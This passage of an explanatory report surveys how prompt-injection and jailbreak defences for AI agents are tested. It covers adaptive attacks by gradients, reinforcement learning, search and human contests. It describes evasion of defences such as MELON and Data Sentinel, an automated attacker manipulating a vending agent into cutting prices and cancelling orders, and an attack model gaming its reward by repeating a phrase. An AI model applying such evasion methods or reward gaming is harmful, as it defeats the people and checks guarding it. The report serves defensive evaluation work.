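Damianakis and Psounis put the problem as an inequality. Let *K* be all the classes of technique that an attacker might use, and let *R*(*c*) be the share of scenarios in which the tool survives the best attacker who uses only class *c*. A test that covers a smaller set of classes, *T*, can at best find the weakest point within *T*:

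> min of *R*(*c*) over *T* ≥ min of *R*(*c*) over *K*

The two sides are equal only if *T* includes a class against which the tool is weakest. Otherwise the test overstates robustness, however many attacks it contains. The gap can be wide even when the attacker adapts. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one technique, imitating the markers that separate turns in a conversation. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently did not use it enough.

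### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, on the USENIX Security 2026 programme, is the largest comparison of static and adaptive results so far. They attacked twelve defences from four families. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero.

*Prompting* defences add or rearrange instructions. Spotlighting marks parts of the text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted material, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, and RPO adds a passage optimised by a program to prevent harmful answers. *Training* defences change the model by training it on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers does this for jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign do it for prompt injection. *Filtering* defences, such as Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor,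 use a separate classifier to check the model's input or output.

The last family of defences depends on *secret knowledge*, a test that the attacker supposedly cannot anticipate. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model does not repeat the key. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the outside text probably caused it.

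All the attacks on these defences followed one loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores how close each came to success, selects the promising ones, and updates the method for producing the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran the loop in four ways:

- *Gradients.* With white-box access, a program can calculate which changes to the text would make the desired output more likely. Text comes in discrete pieces, so the program has to round the ideal change to real words, and much of the benefit can disappear. Nasr and colleagues found this method unreliable and used it only on RPO.
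- *Reinforcement learning.* An attack model writes a text, sees the response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. After 32 such sessions on each example, the training procedure adjusts the attack model so that high-scoring texts become more likely. The attack model also received the methods section of the paper describing each defence.
- *Search.* A program keeps a pool of earlier attempts, and a language model rewrites some of them in the light of what happened. Another model grades each new version from 1 to 10, because a bare "failed" gives the search no sense of direction. The search stopped after at most 800 queries per scenario.
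- *People.* More than 500 participants entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges built from AgentDojo. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it read their text.

The difference is easiest to see on AgentDojo, because Nasr and colleagues ran both the bundled template and the adaptive search on the same 80 scenarios. The figures below show the percentage of scenarios in which each attack succeeded, with the template first and the adaptive search second.

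| Defence | On Gemini 2.5 Pro | On GPT-5 Mini | On MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 30 → 100 | 0 → 75 | 5 → 96 |
| Spotlighting | 28 → 99 | 0 → 47 | 1 → 99 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 → 95 | 0 → 69 | 4 → 99 |
| Protect AI Detector | 15 → 90 | 0 → 81 | 6 → 94 |
| PromptGuard | 26 → 94 | 0 → 75 | 4 → 95 |
| PIGuard | 0 → 71 | 0 → 49 | 0 → 64 |
| Model Armor | 28 → 90 | 0 → 56 | 4 → 82 |
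| MELON | 0 → 89 | 0 → 71 | 0 → 84 |

MetaSecAlign is one of the twelve defences, so its result is in the top row. Its developers had reported 2% on the static test, close to the 5% here, but the search reached 96%.

The GPT-5 Mini column shows another weakness of static testing. The template never worked on that model, even with no defence added, so a defence that did nothing would have appeared to stop every attack. Similarly, the 1% for Spotlighting comes from combining it with MetaSecAlign, which alone had brought the rate down to 5%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting only reduced the template's success rate from 30% to 28%.

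The remaining defences did no better. Nasr and colleagues tested RPO on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, where reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of requests and gradients on 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded on every HarmBench request against Circuit Breakers and in every case they tried against StruQ. It also got past Data Sentinel every time, by redefining the task without interfering with the secret key. Against MELON, the search produced instructions that applied only when the user's real task was running, so the second run showed nothing suspicious. This attack worked in 95% of scenarios on Llama 3.3 70B. The search succeeded in 76% even when it used no information about how MELON works.

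Nasr and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the defences. They followed each defence's original test where they could, so the tasks, models and definitions of success differ. Each scenario in the table also had only one search run, and results varied a lot from run to run. They conclude that the prompting defences offered no improvement over an undefended model. That fits most of the table, but Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a large difference for 80 scenarios. Spotlighting may have a real but limited benefit, or the search may have performed unusually poorly by chance.

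PIGuard held up best on average, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. A filter that blocks enough legitimate email will also block some attacks. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attackers.

The study left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because rewriting the planted text cannot change such a plan. Those defences need a different kind of test.

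### A lesson from image classifiers

Research on image classifiers had already followed the same pattern. After the 2018 paper on obfuscated gradients, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues returned to the problem in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). According to Nasr and colleagues, variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences.

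In earlier work, training an image classifier on adversarial pictures prepared in advance did not protect it from new ones. Classifiers became meaningfully robust only when the training program generated new attacks against the current version of the classifier at every step, and then only to the kind of attack used in training. StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers also rely on training, but they mostly used prepared examples, so their failure is unsurprising.

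Evaluations of language models have since improved, but *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) still found that many defences first reported as effective had limited robustness on more varied data and attacks.

The gap between static and adaptive results is not always large, however. Damianakis and Psounis ran the AgentDojo template and several adaptive attackers against two newer models. On Qwen3.6-35B, the template succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios and the best adaptive attacker in 84.1%. On Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, the template succeeded in 4 of 97 scenarios and the best adaptive attacker in 6, after up to 601 attempts per scenario. The failed attacks alone don't show whether Haiku 5.5 is much harder to fool or whether the attackers, which all used small or medium-sized open models to write their texts, were not good enough to find what would work.

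### Does adaptation help, or just more attempts?

An adaptive attacker usually makes many attempts, while a static test often makes one per scenario. Because language models respond partly at random, the extra attempts alone might explain the adaptive attacker's higher success rate.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark listed at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, separated the two effects. It has 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another. The defender might be reviewing a vendor, drafting replies to support tickets or guarding a password. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees every earlier response, but the defender has no memory of earlier rounds, like an assistant that handles each email separately. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, and each of the nine pairings had five contests per scenario, for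 a total of 945.

After one round, the attackers had succeeded in 0% of contests against Opus, 0% against GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. By round 15, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%. (The abstract in the conference listing for Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher figures, 8.3% to 19.0%.) The contests stopped at round 15 to save computing, while success was still rising, so the final rates are not upper limits.

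Jain and colleagues then repeated three of the scenarios with two kinds of attacker, each with 15 attempts. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those who could not won none. A difference that large would occur by chance less than once in ten thousand experiments, so in these scenarios learning from failure mattered far more than the number of tries. The experiment covered only three scenarios, and the defending models had no real tools to misuse.

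A replay experiment in the same study helps explain why old attacks perform badly in static tests. Jain and colleagues resent 62 successful sequences of messages, unchanged, to all three models. The sequences worked in 67% of trials on the model they had first worked on, but in only 12% on the other two. Sequences from successful attacks on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those from successful attacks on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A public collection of attacks developed against last year's models is therefore likely to make this year's models look safe, whether or not an attacker starting from scratch could break them.

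Adaptive tests can also show that a defence helps. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defender to distrust later additions that contradicted the main document. An attacker that could keep adapting then succeeded in 70 of 270 contests, down from 110. In a scenario where the attacker uses a forged message to get a weak scientific paper accepted, successes fell from 13 of 45 to none. In the password scenario they stayed at 18 of 45. An average across scenarios would not show that the paragraph dealt with one kind of attack and did nothing about another.

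### Many successful attacks, few techniques

Developers use successful attacks to measure a model and then to retrain it. A November 2026 study from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology casts doubt on the idea that a red-teaming tool which finds more attacks is better for both purposes. The study introduces a system called PIPETTE, and *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports its results.

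The researchers compared two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on a small model, Qwen3-4B, over 560 practice tasks. PISmith (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an attack model against a defence it can only query. RL-Hammer works in a broadly similar way. PISmith found working attacks for 69% of the tasks, 7,132 in all, while RL-Hammer found them for 33%, 4,282 in all. The researchers then retrained a copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. Under the worst of the three, the copy trained on PISmith's attacks followed the attacker in 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

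According to the researchers, an automated attacker that finds a working trick tends to repeat it with new wording. A collection of 7,000 attacks may therefore contain only a few techniques, and a model trained on it may learn to resist those and little else. Both tools have checks that reward variety, but the checks compare wording, so changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text can satisfy them.

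This evidence is only suggestive. The two percentages represent 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, and if both copies were equally robust, a gap that large would still appear about one time in ten. The researchers had also picked tasks on which simple attacks already worked. However, the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups they tried. A more serious problem is that the two tools differ in more than variety, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether variety made the difference. Damianakis and Psounis cite a more direct test by another team, in which adding attacks to a model's training that clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

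PIPETTE sorts working attacks by technique and gives the attack tool an extra reward for finding a new technique. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, standard AgentDojo attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average, but attackers who rewrote their text around 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. Because PIPETTE's two parts were used together, it isn't clear how much of the improvement is due to the variety of attacks.

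The variety of attacks also matters when measuring robustness. In Damianakis and Psounis's tests on Qwen3.6-35B, the attacker with the highest success rate broke 84.1% of scenarios and used 21 of the 34 techniques in their classification, but more than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. Their own tool has a mode that works through every technique. In that mode it broke only 42.9% of scenarios but succeeded with 31 techniques. A developer who trained the model to disregard claims of authority might see the stronger attacker's success rate fall sharply and still know little about how the model handles the other techniques. The comparison calls for some caution because Damianakis and Psounis also devised the classification. Their tool's lead was smaller when they compared equal numbers of successes, at about 23 techniques to 20 for the best competitor.

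### People and automated attackers

Nasr and colleagues could compare their automated search with human participants on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while the participants together succeeded in all 29.

Some of the difference arises because the participants' results were pooled. Several hundred people might attempt a scenario, and only one had to succeed, whereas the search had a single run. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. So the contest shows that a crowd of motivated people finds attacks that one automated run misses, but it doesn't show that a typical person is a better attacker than the program.

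The contest also shows that how strong a defense looks depends on what testers count. On the scenario used for MELON, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any of the six models. MELON looks strong by that measure, but it failed if the test is whether anybody got through. Some defended agents had a higher success rate per submission than undefended ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 44% with Spotlighting and 29% without it. Spotlighting did not necessarily make the agent more vulnerable, because people with different skills may have attacked each version.

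By mid-2026, an automated attacker had outperformed human red-teamers in a test at OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the attacker, a model that trains against a changing group of defending models. As the defenders become harder to fool, it has to find new attacks to earn its reward. OpenAI tested it on a copy of a public contest in which 464 people had made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, none of which had been used to train it, and the human red-teamers succeeded in 13%.

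This result overturns the 2025 finding for the best automated attackers, but most testers do not have access to one. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that training their attacker took computing on the same scale as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs, and the company does not share the model. The public tools that made little progress against Claude Haiku 5.5 better represent what an outside tester can run. People also remain useful for attacks that language models refuse to write, a limitation that Jain and colleagues found in their own attackers.

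OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injection attempts now work on it. This large improvement shows that the training worked against GPT-Red. But an attacker is much less useful as a test once the defence has trained against it. The result is weaker evidence about attackers that use different methods, for much the same reason that a static test is.

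### Is the adaptive attacker realistic?

A company might reply that these studies assume an attacker who knows the defence and can try as often as necessary. Real criminals have limited time, usually can't see why an email failed, and may lose their accounts if they keep trying.

Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power in principle, but their search rarely needed it, which weakens the complaint about unlimited effort. Across the combinations of model and defence, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110. These medians leave out the scenarios where the search failed after 800 queries, so they describe the easier cases, but on Gemini 2.5 Pro the search succeeded in most scenarios. One person with an ordinary subscription could easily make a hundred attempts. Other attackers could then copy a successful attack without any skill, since in the replay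 experiment by Jain and colleagues, a sequence that had worked once on a model worked on it again two times in three.

The complaint about feedback is stronger. The search received the filters' confidence scores, which a commercial product would normally hide, and participants in the contest could read the agent's reasoning. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes conditions closer to those a stranger faces. Irarrázaval invited the public to email his assistant, which used Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secret never leaked. The assistant had instructions not to reply, so most senders learned nothing from a failure. Those conditions resemble the experiment in which attackers without any history won none of their 36 contests.

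Irarrázaval's result is encouraging, but his assistant had two advantages that an ordinary user's assistant would not have. At first it read emails in batches, and one obvious attack made it suspicious of the rest, until he changed the set-up. After about 500 emails, it had also written in its memory that it was probably taking part in a security exercise. An open challenge also doesn't show how many senders practised beforehand on their own copy of the assistant.

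Attackers can make up for a lack of feedback from their target by practising beforehand. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of a vending machine run by an AI agent in its office, and a close simulation of the agent. GPT-Red refined its attacks on the simulation and then used them on the real machine, where it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item to sell at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. A criminal would have had a less accurate simulation, but would not need one for an assistant on general sale, because they could practise on the assistant itself.

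An adaptive success rate shows whether a defence would hold against someone who worked to break it. It is a poor forecast of how often customers will suffer an attack in a given month, and Damianakis and Psounis describe their own figures as favouring the attacker. A static test measures neither. A poor score can reveal that a product is weak, because failing against well-known attacks is a problem under any threat model, but a good score is little evidence that the product is secure.

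### A checklist for an adaptive test

A test that makes a serious attempt to break a defence, as Nasr and colleagues recommend, would include the following steps.

1. Write down the threat model, including what the attacker sees after a failed attempt and how many attempts are allowed.
2. Tell the attackers how the defence works. The people who built it should spend some time attacking it too, since they often know best where it is weak.
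3. Run the same attacks on the product without the defence. If they fail there as well, they cannot show that the defence does anything.
4. Aim at the defence's particular mechanism, and let the attack program learn from partial success as well as from the final result.
5. Use more than one attacker, and include skilled people. In the study by Jain and colleagues, three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, although they also used three times as many contests.
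6. Plot success against the number of attempts, and say so if the curve is still rising when the test ends. Converting attempts into money or computing time makes the result easier to compare.
7. Sort the successful attacks by technique, and run separate attacks restricted to techniques that hardly appear.
8. Keep at least one attacker out of the defence's training, and save it for the final test.
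9. Check successes by hand. One of Nasr and colleagues' attack models learned to earn high scores by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defence.
10. Measure how much ordinary work the product still completes with the defence switched on.
11. Make the defence available for others to attack, and publish the failed approaches along with the successful ones.

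## How should resistance to attack be measured?

An attack test produces a record of attempts, each marked as a success or a failure. The same record can yield very different percentages depending on how they are calculated, so a vendor and a critic can both quote correct figures and still seem to disagree about the product.

### Three ways to count successes

Suppose testers set up *N* scenarios, such as an assistant summarising email, and make *n* attempts to hijack each one. The attack success rate *per attempt* is the number of successes divided by all *N* × *n* attempts. The rate *per task* is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The rate *within k attempts* is the chance that an attacker who picks a scenario at random and tries *k* times succeeds at least once. The first two rates are special cases of the third, which equals the per-attempt rate when *k* is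 1 and the per-task rate when *k* is *n*.

If the attempts are interchangeable, testers can work out the whole curve from their counts. When a scenario had *s* successes in *n* attempts, the chance that *k* of those attempts, chosen at random, include a success is

> 1 − C(*n* − *s*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The average over all scenarios is the rate within *k* attempts. This shortcut fails for an attacker who learns from failure, because the tenth attempt then differs from the first. Testers have to let such an attacker run for the full *k* rounds.

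In July 2026 Anthropic published test results for Claude Opus 5, including a test in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. The attacker's success rate was 0.54% for a single attempt and about 3.9% within ten attempts, and it succeeded at least once in 7.1% of scenarios. None of these figures alone shows that 7.5% of attempts succeeded in one scenario and none succeeded in the others, which is a good reason to publish the counts for each scenario.

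The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. In the same test, attackers succeeded in a higher share of attempts against the older Opus 4.8 when it reasoned before acting (7.14%, compared with 6.21% without reasoning), but they broke fewer scenarios (7, compared with 9). In a coding test, when a safeguard inspected incoming content, the per-attempt rate for Claude Mythos 5 fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Differences this small may well be chance, but a reader who saw only one measure would not know that the other gave the opposite result.

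The best measure depends on how the attacker operates. When an attacker sends one hostile email to many people, the success rate per attempt is the most useful measure. At a rate of 0.5%, an email sent to a million assistants would hijack about 5,000 of them, provided the test scenarios resembled the recipients' own. For an attacker who keeps trying against one company, it is better to measure how often an attack succeeds at least once within *k* attempts.

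Testers also have to decide which attempted attacks to count when calculating a success rate. In Anthropic's test of its browser extension, the attacker placed hostile text in web pages, which a model that navigated badly might never reach. Counting those attempts as failed attacks would make such a model look more resistant than it was, so Anthropic counted only the attacks that each model encountered. It reported that 8.0% of these succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, and 1.4% against the same model with Anthropic's newest safeguards. The attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, so the chance that at least one would succeed could be much higher than 1.4%.

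### Repeated attempts against Claude Opus 4.5

Attacks on Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded far more often when more attempts were allowed. The success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) gives these figures, transcribed from a chart in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*.

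The figures come from the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, the firm Gray Swan's test for models that use tools, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* also reports. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) wrongly attributes them to Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attack program, working in coding environments. In the system card for Opus 4.5, the document that describes the model's tests, Anthropic explains that ART reuses attacks from a public contest, selected because they had worked on several models. The attacks were therefore strong but static. In the coding test with Shade, attack success rates for the same model with reasoning turned on were much lower, at 0.3% with one attempt and 10.0% within 200.

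Opus 4.5 is no longer current, and Anthropic has since retired ART because it could no longer distinguish well between the company's newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed in November. The old figures are still useful because they give three points on one curve.

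If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the rate within *k* attempts would be

> 1 − (1 − 0.047)^*k*

which is 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The published rates are lower, especially at a hundred. The coding test departs even further from the formula, since 0.3% per attempt would lead to about 45% within 200.

One likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. In easy scenarios, an attack succeeds within the first few attempts, and further successes add nothing to the count. Later attempts matter only in the harder scenarios, where the chance of success is below average. If each attempt in a scenario has chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of success within *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. This function rises more and more slowly as *p* grows, so its average over unequal scenarios is always below its value at the average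 *p*.

Attempts on the same scenario may also depend on one another. If a model has learned to ignore messages that claim to come from an administrator, ten differently worded messages of that kind will probably all fail, and testers would learn little more from all ten than from one. Dependence can also help the attacker. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, attackers who could see their earlier failures did far better than attackers with the same number of unconnected attempts, so the formula may predict too low a rate for an attacker who learns.

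Extending such a curve beyond the data is risky. The table compares the published results with three invented populations of scenarios, assuming that attempts within each scenario are independent.

| Assumption | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published result | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | not tested |
| All scenarios equally hard | 4.7% | 38% | 99% | 100% |
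| 63% of scenarios fail at 7.5% per attempt; the rest never fail | 4.7% | 34.1% | 63.0% | 63% |
| 60% fail at 7.8% per attempt; the rest at 0.08% | 4.7% | 33.7% | 63.1% | 82% |

The last two populations both match the three published points closely, even though more than a third of the scenarios in one are safe however often the attacker tries, while nearly all of those in the other fail eventually. Narisetty and colleagues say that the failure probability of such a defence "climbs toward certainty under repetition", which is possible, but a plateau would fit the data just as well.

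Even a real plateau would apply only to the attacks in ART's collection. Anthropic expected determined attackers with enough time to do better, and Willison concludes that developers should design their applications assuming that a motivated attacker will find a way to trick the model. That is sensible advice even if the curve levels off, because a 63% failure rate is far too high for an assistant that can send private files to strangers.

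The same shortfall appears in the benchmark that replaced ART. Anthropic reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% within 15. If each attempt had an independent 3.1% chance of success, the 15-attempt rate would be about 38%. The rates for Opus 5 were 0.2% and 2.0%, so it was harder to break in 15 attempts than Sol was in one, at least with this fixed collection of 1,130 attacks.

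### What zero successes can show

When every attack fails, the measured success rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. Suppose each of *n* independent attempts has the same chance *p* of success. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit for *p* is the value at which a run of *n* failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

> (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. Three hundred failed attacks in a row support a claim that the success rate is below 1%. A claim that it is below one in a million needs about three million failed attacks in a row.

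In Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5, the product with its strongest safeguards on withstood attacks from professional red-teamers in all 129 scenarios, with ten attempts in each. If the scenarios are treated as the sample, the upper limit on the share of such scenarios that these attackers could break within ten attempts is 2.3%. Dividing 3 by all 1,290 attempts gives a smaller upper limit of 0.23% per attempt, but this assumes that the ten attempts in each scenario are independent. The 15 successes in the computer-use test all fell in one scenario, which suggests that outcomes cluster by scenario.

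Opus 4.8 failed in one of the same 129 scenarios, which gives an upper limit of about 3.6% on its failure rate. The test therefore does not show that Opus 5 was safer than Opus 4.8 with these safeguards on, although Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 with them off.

A small test can make zero successful attacks look more impressive than it is. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that no attack had worked on Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning when it operated a computer, even within 200 attempts per scenario, and called the benchmark fully saturated. The percentages for 200 attempts are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the test had 14 scenarios. Zero failures in 14 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 19%. Without extended reasoning, the same model failed in 28.6% of the scenarios. Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks, which was the right response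 because the existing ones could no longer reveal failures.

The limit of 3/*n* applies only to the mixture of attacks and scenarios that testers sampled, and does not cover new kinds of attack. If all 3,000 test emails contained written instructions and all failed, the result does not limit the success rate of instructions hidden in an image.

Even for familiar attacks, the limit applies to an average, while a real attacker looks for the rare email that works. A long run of failed attacks is therefore better evidence if the attacker was searching for weaknesses than if the attacks were chosen at random, although the formula gives the same limit for two runs of equal length.

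### Measuring the cost of an attack

Counting attempts ignores how much computation each one takes. Putting a harmful request into a ready-made role-play takes almost none, while one step of a gradient attack can require more than a hundred passes through the model. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures effort as the number of arithmetic operations an attack uses. It estimates that one pass of *L* tokens (words or pieces of words) through a model with *N* parameters takes about 2*NL* operations, then adds up the operations for all passes through the target model, the judge and any model that helps write the attack.

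Researchers tested ten open models with at most 8 billion parameters. One attack, JailBroken, picks from eight ready-made disguises for a harmful request. PAIR uses a second model to rewrite the request after each refusal. GCG uses gradients to build a string of odd characters that makes the target more likely to comply. Each attack had up to ten steps on each of 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, and the researchers repeated every run with ten random seeds.

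For each limit on the number of steps, they plotted the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded against the average computing it had used. The result is a *risk-compute curve*. The *compute to 50% risk* is the average computing used by the time the attack has succeeded on half the requests, and is infinite if the attack never gets that far. Some of their results show how similar success rates can hide different costs:

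| Model | Attack | Success within ten steps | Compute to 50% risk (trillions of operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3 8B, before safety training | JailBroken | 100% | 9.2 |
| Tulu3 8B, before safety training | PAIR | 100% | 11.2 |
| Tulu3 8B, before safety training | GCG | 100% | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | JailBroken | 99% | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | JailBroken | 94% | 22.8 |

All three attacks on Tulu3 had a success rate of 100%, but GCG used more than six times as much computing as JailBroken to reach the halfway point. JailBroken's success rates on the two Qwen models differed by only five percentage points, but it needed nearly three times as much computing for one as for the other.

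The full curve can show more than either summary figure. When PAIR attacked two versions of Qwen3-4B, the version with extra safety training was easier to break on a small budget but harder on a larger one. A comparison at a single budget would not have shown this reversal. The safety-trained version was weaker against GCG throughout, with the attack succeeding 67% of the time, compared with 36% for the original. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that its safety training used attacks in ordinary language, which look nothing like GCG's strings.

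These measurements include no attacks designed for a particular defence, and the researchers acknowledge that their judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, makes mistakes. The compute totals also look too low by the paper's own formula. A single 2,000-token call to that judge would take about 32 trillion operations, more than the total listed for JailBroken on either Qwen model. The totals need checking, though the rankings may still hold.

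A more basic objection is that making attacks require more computing may not stop anyone. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks take more resources than realistic attackers have, much as cryptographers rate a cipher by the work needed to break it. Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, would not count a defense as real protection if it could be broken with a day of work on a cluster of graphics processors. Ciphers are secure because breaking them would take more computing than anyone could ever buy. The attacks in *Risk Under Pressure* took far less. A full GCG run took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for all 200 requests, or roughly one to three minutes per request. A hobbyist could still run such an attack if it took 20 times as much computing.

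The effort per victim can be lower still. An attacker may spend three days finding a jailbreak and then share it with thousands of people, or develop it on a small open model and use it on a larger one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues used GCG to transfer attacks from a small model to a larger one, 15% of the requests worked on the larger model. The success rate then levelled off, so extra computing on the small model did not help much. Counting operations can also be misleading for hosted products, because the vendor runs the target model and the attacker pays only for access.

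Comparing defences by the time and money an attack takes is therefore useful, but it supports a security claim only when the claim is about a specified kind of attacker. Three days of new work for every mailbox might deter a criminal looking for card numbers, but not an intelligence agency interested in one minister's email. This is easier to judge in units an attacker would use to decide whether to attack, which is one reason that FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimates costs in dollars and the UK's AI Security Institute counts hours of expert work.

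### How judges distort low success rates

All these measures depend on a judge to decide which attempts succeeded. When successes are rare, even an accurate judge can produce a badly wrong success rate, because misclassifying a small fraction of the many failures can add a large number of false successes relative to the real ones.

Suppose testers make 10,000 attempts and 50 of them, or 0.5%, succeed. The judge correctly marks 90% of the successes but also marks 2% of the failures as successes. It therefore counts 45 real successes and 199 false ones, and the reported rate is 2.4%, almost five times the true one. A second product with a true rate of 0.1% would score about 2.1%, so the fivefold difference between the products would almost disappear from the reported rates.

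Testers who know the judge's error rates can correct for them. Let *s* be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, *f* the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes, and *r* the true rate. The reported rate *q* is then

> *q* = *s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)

and solving for the true rate gives

> *r* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, (0.0244 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) gives the true rate of 0.5%. But the correction is very sensitive to *f*. If the testers believed *f* was 1.5%, they would calculate a rate of 1.1%, and if they believed it was 2.5%, they would get a negative number.

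When successes are rare, it is usually better to check the flagged attempts by hand. In the example, people would read 244 transcripts and confirm 45 successes. They would also need to read a random sample of the other 9,756 attempts to look for successes the judge missed. If they read 500 and found none, the 3/*n* rule would put the share of missed successes below 0.6%, or about 59 attempts. The testers could then report a confirmed success rate of 0.45% and an upper limit of roughly 1.0%.

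False positives distort success rates within *k* attempts even more. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of failed attacks as successes, and its errors are independent, it will record at least one success in 98% of scenarios after 200 attempts at each, even if no attack worked. An error rate of 0.1% would still produce a false success in 18% of scenarios. Real judges tend to repeat their mistakes on similar answers, which makes the effect smaller but harder to calculate.

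Anthropic used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge in its browser test of Opus 4.5. It said the judge sometimes produced false positives but missed almost no real successes, and called the results a conservative estimate of robustness. That is fair for a single product, since false positives make it look weaker than it is, but they could hide a difference between two products. By July 2026 Anthropic had switched to a program that checked whether the injection had worked, which is usually possible when an attack aims at a specific action.

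It is often unclear whether a jailbreak has succeeded. When Anthropic tested how often Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to harmful requests, its judge flagged many answers that discouraged drug use but included some practical detail, according to the September 2026 system card. Whether these answers are failures depends on the purpose of the test.

The same system card describes a similar disagreement over cyberattacks. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help build working exploits and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that its policy allowed every request the model had fulfilled. The testers obtained an exploit in four sessions, but only with help from a second, weaker model. The number of breaks is therefore 11 if candidate breaks count, 4 if exploits built with the second model's help count,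 and 0 if Fable 5.1 must produce the exploit alone. Testers should define success before they start, and ideally someone other than the vendor should apply the definition.

### Weighing security against usefulness

An email assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. A security score therefore means little without a measure of how much the defence hinders legitimate users, such as the share of ordinary tasks completed or the share of harmless requests refused.

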